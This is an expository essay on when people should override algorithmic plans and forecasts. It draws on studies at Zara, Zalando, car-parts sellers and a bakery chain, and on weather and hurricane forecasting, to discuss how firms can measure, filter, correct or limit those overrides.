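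Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of departure. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and uses it to find a better solution. For example, she might see that a soft item will fold smaller than its listed dimensions. In a complexity deviation, she is unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly. If the items fit the box in only one arrangement, she may give up looking for it and take a larger box.

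Switching boxes takes time and uses more material. Sun and colleagues therefore built a new algorithm that used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it by randomly assigning orders to the new or the original algorithm. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to a summary of the study by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

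Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved is better evidence of improvement, because an algorithm can always reduce departures from its recommendations by recommending what workers would have done anyway, even if this doesn't improve the work.

Even with this solution, workers switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages. Prescribing a larger box for every package at risk would be wasteful, because under the original algorithm workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of these packages.

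The trial also casts doubt on whether the original instructions were sound. They were efficient if the only aim was to fill boxes tightly and every worker could pack perfectly. If the worker's time also counts, a slightly larger box may be the better plan from the start. Similarly, a staff rota that minimises wages may be a poor plan if it needs 40 last-minute shift swaps. A manager who simplifies it is accounting for work that the model left out, even though she may appear to be wasting money.

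### Keeping to an old goal at Zara

Planners may also judge a plan by a different goal from the model's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied this at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers cut prices every week during clearance sales. Zara introduced a system that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. The system raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a two-country pilot. Managers could override it, but Zara expected them to follow it because their pay rose with the revenue they generated.

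Zara's managers often didn't follow the prices the system recommended. In the autumn–winter 2010 sales, they followed the recommendation in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and in 46.4% where franchises ran them. Franchise managers set a lower price than recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Managers commonly cut prices that the system had recommended leaving unchanged.

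Before the system arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to see how long it would last, and cut the price if it would outlast the sale. This simple rule can lose money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left for the last week. It would sell 70 at €50 each, for €3,500, or all 100 at €30 each, for €3,000. The higher price earns €500 more but leaves 30 coats on the rack, where everyone can see them, whereas the €500 lost by cutting the price would be invisible.

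Managers' decisions suggest they were still following the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that stock was expected to last was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of departing from the recommendation and a 10.8% increase in the size of departures. Managers there also departed more often when they had more prices to set. Under the old practice, they had reduced their workload by merging groups of products into a single price. Franchise managers tended slightly to do the opposite, following the system more when they had more prices to set.

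Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen. Displaying the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise had no significant effect by itself. Displaying it with a reference point that made the number easier to interpret raised franchise managers' adherence by 9.5 percentage points.

Managers changed their decisions with the new display although the system's calculations stayed the same, which supports the view that some had been pursuing the wrong goal out of habit. This doesn't explain every override, because adherence among franchise managers rose 9.5 points from 46.4%, so they still departed from more than four recommendations in ten. The display may also have worked partly by showing managers what head office cared about.

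### When the model's goal is incomplete

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the overrides did not come from a conflict between the system's goal and the managers' own costs or incentives. They contrast Zara with other companies, including Alibaba, where the algorithm left out something relevant and its designers improved it once they understood why people overrode it.

A bakery chain in Central Europe is a less clear-cut case. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions and interviewed staff about why they overruled the chain's forecasting system. They found that the overrides were deliberate. Some were based on what staff could see, smell or feel, or on local circumstances that the system did not consider. Others were based on motives that were central to their craft but did not serve economic efficiency.

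Staff's sensory knowledge is information the model lacks, and whether it justifies an override depends on how much it improves the forecast. Craft motives have to be judged differently, because a baker who bakes extra bread may agree with the forecast. Interviews are good evidence that staff have these motives, but weaker evidence of how often the motives lead to overrides, because people may give a respectable reason for a decision they made out of habit.

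Suppose the system expects a shop to sell 80 loaves a day, but the baker makes 95 because she thinks a good bakery shouldn't have bare shelves in the last hour of the day. If the forecast is right, 15 loaves go unsold each day. At €1 per unsold loaf, her standard costs €4,500 over a 300-day year. The owner should decide whether that is too much. If the owner agrees with the baker's standard, the system's goal is incomplete and the override is right. If the owner has considered the cost and rejected it, then even with good motives the baker is overriding a sound plan.

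Zara had chosen revenue as the goal and tied managers' pay to it, so cutting prices just to clear the racks was an error. The bakery case can't be settled the same way unless someone at the chain has decided how much its craft standards are worth. If no one has, counting the baker's extra loaves as forecasting errors assumes that those standards are worth nothing.

When planners override a model out of personal interest, it can also look as if the model is missing a goal. If customers complain to a shop manager about empty shelves but another department pays for the waste, she has a reason to order too much every week. If the model already weighs waste against missed sales correctly, her employer should change what she is held responsible for rather than the model.

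It helps to keep the goal separate from the forecast. If the baker enters 95 as her sales forecast, anyone who reviews it will conclude that she forecasts badly. She should leave the forecast at 80 and record the other 15 loaves as a choice about how full to keep the shelves. If she makes the same choice every day and the owner approves, the chain can build that choice into the system so that she no longer needs to override the plan.

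Some standards are harder to build into a planning model. A baker may be able to tell that a batch isn't good enough to sell without being able to state a rule a computer could apply. The chain can still record how often she rejects a batch and what the rejected batches cost, but she has to be the one who decides.

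## What overrides do to results in organisations

The bakery chain can easily check some of its bakers' overrides. If the system forecasts sales of 80 loaves, a baker raises it to 95, and customers ask for 84, the chain can see that the system's forecast was closer. Overrides of plans are harder to check. If a Zara manager cuts a coat's price from €50 to €30, the company learns how many coats sell at €30 but not how many would have sold at €50. Measuring the effect of overriding a plan therefore takes an experiment or a careful comparison with similar cases.

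### Scoring both versions of a forecast

Many firms check forecast adjustments with a method called forecast value added, which Doherty (2024) describes in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*. The firm keeps the software's forecast and the version people adjusted, and compares both with what happened. It also scores a naive forecast, such as a repeat of last month's sales, as a baseline for the other two.

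*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example in which the system forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and actual sales are 580. Any adjustment in the wrong direction makes a forecast worse, and here the error grows from 20 units to 70, or from 3.4% of actual sales to 12.1%.

An adjustment in the right direction can also make a forecast worse. Suppose the shampoo planner raises a forecast of 1,000 bottles to 1,400 because of a promotion. If the shop sells 1,250, the error falls from 250 bottles to 150. If it sells 1,150, the error rises from 150 to 250, even though the promotion did increase sales. An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast only if it is less than twice the original error.

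Scoring the original and adjusted forecasts against sales can mislead when the forecast affects how much is sold. If a planner cuts a forecast from 1,000 bottles to 800 and the shop stocks only 800, it can't sell more than that. Her forecast will look accurate even if customers wanted 1,000.

### Adjustments at four companies

The best-known study of this kind is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which collected over 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a retailer and three manufacturers (of medicines, food and cleaning products). Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

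An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), has fuller results. Planners had adjusted only 19% of the forecasts, because the retailer left most of its forecasts alone, so the evidence about adjustments comes from roughly 12,000 forecasts. The table shows the errors in these forecasts before and after planners adjusted the forecasts, as a percentage of actual sales.

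| | Average error, system | Average error, adjusted | Median error, system | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. On average, the raised forecasts were about as inaccurate as repeating the previous month's sales, a method with an error of 39.8%.

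At the manufacturers, 34% of planners' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones. The size of an adjustment mattered more than whether it was upward or downward. Among upward adjustments, the larger half went the right way 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%, little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good evidence, because such changes take nerve. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, often encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

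Some of the gap between upward and downward adjustments may come from how the study measured error. A forecast of 1,000 is 100% too high if sales turn out to be 500, but a forecast of 500 is only 50% too low if sales turn out to be 1,000. Percentage errors therefore penalise forecasts more heavily when they are too high. The study also measured actual sales, so low stock may have made some downward adjustments look better than they were. The difference in how often planners chose the wrong direction doesn't depend on percentages, but it is much smaller than the difference in average error.

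Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments at the manufacturers reduced average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. These figures aren't comparable because, according to the 2006 results, the first is an average over all the forecasts that planners adjusted and the second is an average over only those they lowered. The improvement under a ban would have been about 9 points when averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, which is still more than twice what the companies achieved.

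The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting demand. They might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 even if they expected to sell 500, so the retailer's results, which look terrible, are not a fair measure of their forecasting. The practice was still bad, because other managers could mistake the numbers for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

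This confusion seems common and hard to prevent. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people forecast higher demand when the company had a high target for keeping products in stock, although they had been told to predict the most likely demand. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target had a stronger effect during promotions. A firm should therefore record extra stock separately from expected demand, as with the baker's extra loaves.

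### The same question across six studies

The four companies might have been unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using the same methods throughout. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved them.

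Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improved accuracy, apparently meaning the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. A firm therefore can't assume its planners are close to the average, and has to measure how accurate their adjustments are.

The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the system lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or less informative. This seriously weakens the argument from private information, which is the main reason firms let planners adjust forecasts. Planners may still have had such information but given it the wrong weight, as the people who read Meehl's case files did.

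Planners can make weak use of private information and still improve accuracy, because they can improve a bad forecast just by noticing that it looks wrong. The retailer's system forecasts were less accurate than the naive forecast, and the software at all four companies was far from best practice. When the software forecasts badly, the firm may gain more from fixing it, which would correct every forecast, than from keeping people to correct forecasts one product at a time.

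### Blocking overrides at random

For prices and stock orders, a firm can't judge overrides just by comparing the plans that people overrode with the plans they left alone. Suppose managers cut the prices of coats that are selling badly. Those coats then earn €80 a week on average, when they might have earned only €70 without the cut. The coats that managers leave alone earn €100 on average, so the comparison makes the price cuts look harmful even though they may have helped.

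Blocking some overrides at random reveals the missing €70. Managers submit their overrides as usual, and a computer randomly chooses which ones to carry out. Because the choice is random, the difference in earnings between the overrides carried out and those blocked estimates the average effect of overriding, which in this example is a gain of €10 a week.

Blocking works less well when products compete with each other. If it leaves one pair of boots at a higher price, customers may buy a similar pair whose price a manager has cut. The experiment would then exaggerate the benefit of the cut, because some of those sales only moved from one pair to the other. Firms can reduce this problem by putting similar products in the same group.

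### Two experiments with car parts

Two field experiments at sellers of car parts found opposite average effects from overrides. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested what happened when merchants could override a data-driven decision tool, and found that their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But the merchants beat the tool on products in their growth stage and did worse on mature and declining products. A growing product's short sales history may be a poor guide to its future, so a merchant has more to add.

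Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants raised profit by 4.92% when they adjusted the forecasts an algorithm used to set stock levels. In the earlier experiment, merchants overrode the tool's decisions instead. People may do better when they supply information and leave the calculation to a computer, which would fit the evidence from Meehl's book. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments may also have differed in their products, merchants and algorithms.

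The 2025 experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about four in five established products. Overriding this often is less worrying than it would be in a yes-or-no task, because a numerical forecast is almost always off by some amount, and a small adjustment can improve even a reasonable one.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele explain in the study's appendix when adjustments reduce error. Let *ε* be the error in the algorithm's forecast, meaning the forecast minus actual demand, and let *η* be the merchant's change. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

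var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

Any change *η* to the algorithm's forecast adds noise of var(*η*) to the error variance. The change reduces the total variance only if it tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, strongly enough that its covariance with the algorithm's error, cov(*ε*, *η*), is below −½ var(*η*). A merchant with real private information can therefore still make forecasts worse if the noise she adds outweighs the benefit of her information.

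In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the error, but their covariance with the algorithm's error was −2,065, which reduced the variance by twice that amount, or 4,130. The net reduction was about 1,769. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, so when the merchants made a change of 100 units, the change needed was about 87 on average. This ratio is well above the one-half needed for an adjustment to be worthwhile, and it suggests that the merchants overreacted only slightly.

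The 20% of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 97% of the total gain from merchants' adjustments, while adjustments to three of the lower-earning tenths probably lost money. If merchants had adjusted only the top-earning 30%, the total gain would have been about 7% larger. That estimate uses the same data used to choose the 30% cutoff, so a firm would need to test the rule on new decisions before relying on it.

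The experiment also shows how profit can rise when average accuracy doesn't. For established products, forecasts were almost equally accurate with and without the merchants. But the merchants' forecasts seem to have been better for the higher-earning half and worse for the lower-earning half, though the second difference could easily be chance. These effects cancel out in an average that counts every product equally, but not in profit, because errors on higher-earning products cost more.

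### Zalando's experiments with prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a study in which the fashion retailer Zalando blocked price overrides at random. Every week an algorithm sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can increase the discount but not reduce it. They must use the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it.

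Zalando ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. To limit risk, its first experiment blocked overrides only from the worse half. This experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. A 13-day experiment then covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. The managers didn't know about at least the smaller experiment. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

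| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment: predicted worse half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: predicted worse half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: predicted better half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override reduced revenue from these products without significantly changing profit. Across the whole assortment, neither changed significantly, because managers had repriced only about 7% of the products on sale in each country.

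Overrides differ greatly in quality, which the average does not show. When Zalando blocked the overrides that its ranking favoured, profit fell by about a third. The managers who made those overrides had set discounts that earned money the algorithm would have missed.

The evidence against the worse half is less consistent. The 237% increase is so large partly because the products were earning so little. With the overrides in place, losses in one part of this group would have offset profits in the rest, so even a moderate gain was large relative to the total. In the bigger experiment, blocking similarly ranked overrides raised profit by 11%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 30%. Both results suggest that blocking these overrides raises profit, but a firm is unlikely to see its profit triple.

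Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Sales in the smaller experiment fell by 65% when Zalando blocked the overrides, which left far more stock in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to clear those clothes at a bigger discount, some of the extra profit would disappear.

Huelden and colleagues think that bad overrides came from overconfidence, and especially from applying one discount everywhere. A price that suits Germany may be too low in Poland. They think good overrides came from managers exceeding the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, when its own forecast supported a bigger discount. If they are right, some of the best overrides succeeded because managers had permission to follow the forecast further than the algorithm could.

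### New products, uncertain demand and pressure from owners

A study at a car-parts retailer examined where managers' judgement helps with stocking decisions and what can spoil that judgement. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole summarise the study in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, published in FM magazine. The retailer sells nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000, so a model recommends which parts each shop should stock.

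In the product category studied, managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. Nearly four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation when overriding it might have improved the result. They made the right decision 53% of the time. Accepting every recommendation could have been right up to about 80% of the time, though the true figure is lower if some of the mistaken overrides changed a faulty recommendation in the wrong direction.

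Managers improved decisions about new products, which have little sales history, and about products with volatile demand. This agrees with the results for growth-stage products in both car-parts experiments. But managers hardly concentrated their overrides on these cases. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%.

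Pressure from independent shop owners made managers' decisions worse. These owners wanted to hold less stock and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more. Managers overrode the model no more often for independent shops than for the company's own, but they reduced the recommended stock in 37% of their overrides for independent shops, against 7% for company shops, and often removed parts that would probably have sold. Independent owners may have judged these cuts differently from the retailer, because they pay for unsold parts. Selling on consignment, so that owners pay only for parts that sell, would bring their interests closer to the retailer's.

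This study was not an experiment, and the researchers judged whether a decision was "right" by estimating what would have sold. Its overall error rates are therefore less certain than the profit figures from random blocking. The change in direction for independent shops is harder to attribute to these limitations.

### What the college advisers' records can show

Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 students to ordinary advising or to a programme in which specially trained advisers used computer alerts and reviewed students' degree plans. After four years, students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions in the trial where the programme had significant benefits.

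The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much the advisers' discretion contributed. Schechtman and colleagues looked for that contribution in the advisers' records by pairing students with nearly identical data and checking whether the adviser's actions for each student helped to predict the student's later results. If so, the adviser may have known something that wasn't in the data.

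Five of the 20 types of intervention passed the test, so they plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, or about two-thirds. Three of the five, including correcting a student's schedule, were associated with lower grades. The advisers may have harmed students, or they may have picked out students who were already in trouble. Advice about which courses to take was associated with staying enrolled, but students who ask for that advice probably intend to stay anyway.

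Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can show by itself whether advisers use their knowledge well, because the records could be exactly the same either way. The personal details in the advisers' notes support the view that they do. Random blocking would give a clearer answer, but it would mean withholding help from students whose advisers thought they needed it.

### Filtering overrides

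Zalando's results support filtering, which means letting people propose any override but carrying out only those that a score predicts will do well. A firm must be able to calculate this score before the results come in. Zalando could take its score from the profit forecasts behind its prices. A firm that uses a filter should test its score by blocking some overrides at random, and test it again whenever it changes the model or the planners' role.

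A filter that uses the model's forecast can't account for information the model lacks. If the shampoo planner adds 400 bottles for a promotion agreed by phone, the system will predict 400 unsold bottles and block the change, even though she has a very good reason for it. A firm should therefore let planners bypass the filter when they can name a specific fact the model doesn't have, and check later whether those exceptions were worth making.

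A gentler version warns planners and lets them decide. In *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (2024), Niels van Hove of the software company Aera Technology suggests prompting planners to think again when a change looks likely to make the forecast worse. Planners can still act on information the model lacks, but they will ignore the prompts if too many are false alarms.

### Correcting overrides

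A firm can also resize the planner's adjustment before applying it. If upward adjustments have averaged twice the size needed, the system adds 200 bottles when the planner asks for 400. Fildes and colleagues estimated such corrections from about 80% of each company's data, separately for upward and downward adjustments, and tested them on the rest. The table shows average errors in the test data.

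| | System forecast | Planner's adjusted forecast | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Correction helped most where planners had reduced accuracy the most. It did little for the manufacturers' downward adjustments because those were already close to the right size. For their upward adjustments, it lowered the average error only to about that of the system's unadjusted forecasts, but it lowered the median error below both the system's and the planners'.

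The 2025 reanalysis also found that correcting planners' bias improved forecasts. Van Hove cites research by Brau and colleagues in which this kind of correction beat other ways of combining people and models in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

To correct planners' adjustments, a firm has to store every forecast before and after adjustment and have enough past adjustments to estimate the bias. It can't use another company's formula, because Fildes and colleagues found that biases differed substantially between companies. The bias also has to stay stable, but the correction may change it. A planner who learns that the system halves her adjustments can ask for 800 bottles when she wants 400. Others may put less effort into their judgements if they expect a computer to change them. The firm therefore has to keep re-estimating the bias, and should probably tell planners what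 the correction does and why.

### Limiting overrides

The simplest policy is to allow fewer overrides. Small adjustments seem the obvious ones to restrict, because they are so often wrong and planners spend so much time on them. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

Fildes and colleagues tested what would happen if companies cancelled the smallest half of their forecast adjustments, and found that accuracy did not reliably improve. For forecasts that the manufacturers had lowered, average error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the small reductions had been in the right direction. Small adjustments may still not be worth the time, but the reason to ban them would be to save work, not to improve forecasts.

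Banning upward adjustments would have improved the manufacturers' average accuracy, but it would also stop the shampoo planner from raising her forecast for a real promotion. It would be safer to require stronger evidence, so that she could raise a forecast only after recording the reason and checking the effect of similar past promotions. Her firm would have to make sure the records were usable. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they studied did so effectively.

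The 2025 car-parts results suggest limiting overrides according to how much profit each product earns. Merchants would review the products that bring in most of the profit, along with new and fast-growing ones, and leave the rest to the algorithm. This would save time and avoid harmful overrides. Each firm needs evidence of where its own planners help, since the best cut-off may differ between companies.

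Firms should be careful about how they measure such a policy. Kraft Heinz tracks the share of forecasts that nobody has changed by hand. This measure is useful when a firm knows that adjusting those forecasts doesn't improve them. But if managers reward planners for raising the share, they can do it by accepting every forecast, including those that are clearly wrong.

Removing all power to override would be risky even where routine overrides lose money. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing systems that listed a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny each. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Such failures are too rare to affect the average in a two-week experiment. A firm can block most routine overrides and still let any employee stop an obviously absurd price.

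## How experts learn where a model can be trusted

A firm that lets planners override a model only with good reason relies on them to know where the model goes wrong. In the earlier car-parts experiment, merchants did better than the tool on growing products but worse on mature ones. They would have done better overall if they had known this and overridden the tool only on growing products. Planners can learn such patterns from experience, but only if their work gives them the right information.

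### When experience produces reliable intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Despite these different backgrounds, they agreed on more than they had expected.

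Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. Some nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but by going through particular cases with them, researchers found real signs behind their judgments. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

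Recognition works only when the situation contains cues that reliably predict the outcome and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The nurses met both conditions, but experts who forecast political events years ahead meet neither, and in a long study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Confidence doesn't show whether someone has met these conditions, because a skilled intuition and a baseless one feel the same. Experts can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging a firm's unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Similarly, a planner may be excellent at judging what customers will buy but have little idea where her forecasting model fails.

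### Learning about a model instead of the world

A planner who judges a model has to learn which features of a case tend to accompany the model's mistakes. This can be easier or harder than learning to predict the outcomes themselves. Sales of a new shampoo may be close to unpredictable, but if the model's forecasts for new products are too high four times out of five, she can learn to lower them. It is harder when ordinary weekly sales are easy to predict and the model's few errors come from random typing mistakes, which leave her no pattern to learn.

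Planners can't learn from a model's regular errors if they can't see them. For example, if a forecast is always too low, a shop may stock so little that the missed demand never appears in its sales.

A good model also gives its users little practice at recognizing faulty plans. Suppose a planner reviews 1,000 plans a year and 5% of them are faulty, with five equally common causes. She can see each kind of fault about ten times a year. If a better model cuts the share of faulty plans to 1%, she can see each kind only about twice, which is very little to learn a pattern from.

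Computers can learn from a model's regular errors too. Kahneman and Klein point out that people usually find simple, strong cues if they get enough rapid feedback, but statistical methods are better at finding weak cues and using them consistently. If the forecasts for new products are usually 20% too high, the firm can correct them all automatically. The planner then no longer needs to adjust for that error, and if she keeps lowering the forecasts out of habit, she makes them worse. She is left with the errors that are too rare for a formula or that depend on facts outside the data.

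### Seeing only one side of the result

Planners usually see how the plan they chose turned out, but rarely learn how the other plan would have. A planner who often overrides the model can therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Suppose a planner at a haulage firm receives 200 delivery routes a year from a model. She replaces 100 of them, mostly short trips around a city she knows well, and keeps the other 100, mostly long trips across the country. At the end of the year, 90 deliveries on her routes have arrived on time, compared with 85 on the model's. She concludes that she plans better than the model.

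But short trips usually arrive on time whoever plans them. If the model's original routes for those trips would have been on time 93 times, her overrides caused three extra late deliveries. She can't tell, because each of her ten late lorries met roadworks or an accident, and the three that would have been on time on the model's routes look just like the other seven, so she may override more next year.

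Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, which is worse than being incomplete. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked", and Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

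A planner learns less about a model when she overrides it than when she follows it, because she doesn't see how the rejected plans would have turned out. If she always replaces its plans for city routes, for example, she will never find out that an update has fixed them. She can reduce the problem by keeping each rejected plan and working out afterwards how it would have done, where the records allow it. Otherwise, her firm has to carry out some of the plans she would have rejected, as Zalando did with its prices.

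### What weather forecasters learn about their models

Weather forecasters get much better feedback because a forecast doesn't change the weather. If a model predicts rain and the forecaster predicts a dry day, the next day shows which forecast was right, whichever one the public received. Forecasters make this comparison day after day, for the same places and often with several models at once.

*Minding the Weather* (2017), a book by Robert Hoffman, Daphne LaDue and colleagues on how expert forecasters think, says they have massive and highly organised knowledge and strategies for reasoning with it. This knowledge covers both the weather and the models.

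Forecasters learn a model's errors by region, season and type of weather, and the errors often have a physical explanation. Many models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate one set of values for each, so they can barely represent a valley narrower than a box. On a clear, calm winter night, cold air drains into the valley and collects there, and the temperature can fall well below the forecast. A local forecaster learns to lower the forecast on those nights and to leave it alone when the wind is strong enough to mix the air. Mount Washington Observatory's *The Art of the Game* describes this kind of work on a mountain, where forecasters combine model output with experience of very small-scale local weather.

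She needs fewer examples because she knows the cause. Someone who had only noticed that the forecast was sometimes too warm would need many nights to find the pattern, and might settle on the wrong one, such as "too warm in January".

She can also look for errors before the outcome is known. A weather model calculates forward from an estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, so an error in that estimate spreads into the forecast. Forecasters compare the estimate, or the first few hours of the forecast, with satellite images, radar and readings from ground stations, balloons and aircraft. If the model has a band of rain 50 miles west of where the radar shows it, a town to the east will probably get the rain earlier than predicted.

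The US National Hurricane Center has automated one such check. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the noon run of the main American global model isn't ready until about four o'clock, an hour after the centre issues its forecast. The centre therefore takes that morning's six o'clock run and shifts it so that its prediction for noon matches the storm's observed position and strength. This removes the error that has already appeared, but forecasters still have to judge whether its cause will keep pushing the forecast off course.

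A retail planner can use the same method by comparing the stock level in the system with what is on the shelf before she looks at the recommended order. If the system shows 150 bottles in the stockroom and she finds none, she knows the order is too small before next week's sales come in.

### What hurricane forecasters add to their models

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting its position and wind speed at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with a careful reconstruction of what the storm did. It scores the models on the same cases, so a forecaster can see where she improved on them and where she should have followed them.

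The centre also allows for how hard the storms were to predict. It calculates skill as

skill = 100 × (*b* − *e*) / *b*

where *e* is the error of the forecast and *b* is the error of a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 60, the skill is 70%. In the Atlantic in 2025, errors in predicted wind speed from 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40% to 50% above their five-year average. Yet skill stayed near its record, because the baseline's errors rose by up to 90%. Without a baseline, forecasters might have concluded that their methods had got worse. Firms that score a naive forecast alongside their planners' forecasts can make the same allowance for a difficult year.

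The table compares the official forecast with the models' forecasts. Forecasters can see the models' forecasts when they make the official one, so the comparison measures what their judgement adds.

| Forecast | Result for the official forecast |
|---|---|
| Atlantic storm tracks, 2023–25 | About as skilful as the best combinations of models |
| Atlantic storm tracks, 2025 | Better than those combinations, slightly worse than Google DeepMind's model up to 72 hours ahead |
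| Eastern Pacific storm tracks, 2025 | Better than the combinations from 48 hours ahead, worse than DeepMind's model over the same period |
| Rapid strengthening, both regions, 2023–25 | Detected more cases than the models, with a better overall score |

On average, expert judgement has added little accuracy to the best combined guidance on where a storm will go. It has made the forecasts steadier, since the official track changed less from one forecast to the next than the models' tracks did. Steadiness matters to a town deciding whether to evacuate, but a forecaster who values it too much will be slow to accept a real change.

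Judgement seems to add most when a storm strengthens rapidly, which the centre defines as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It scores forecasts of these episodes by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. A forecaster who catches six of ten episodes and raises four false alarms scores 6/14, or 0.43. Warning about every storm would catch all ten, but the many false alarms would give a low score. Official forecasts beat the models on this measure, so their advantage didn't come just from issuing more warnings.

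The record doesn't show how they did it. They may have known when the models tend to miss rapid strengthening, or made better use of readings from aircraft inside the storm. Despite all this feedback, the forecasters also make consistent errors. In 2025 their Atlantic tracks fell too far to the north-east or east-north-east, and the error grew with the length of the forecast.

Kahneman and Klein cite weather forecasters as people who know the limits of their expertise and recognize when someone in another office understands the local weather better. They also report that forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Even excellent feedback on ordinary days gives forecasters limited practice with rare events like hail.

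### Forecasting with machine-learning models

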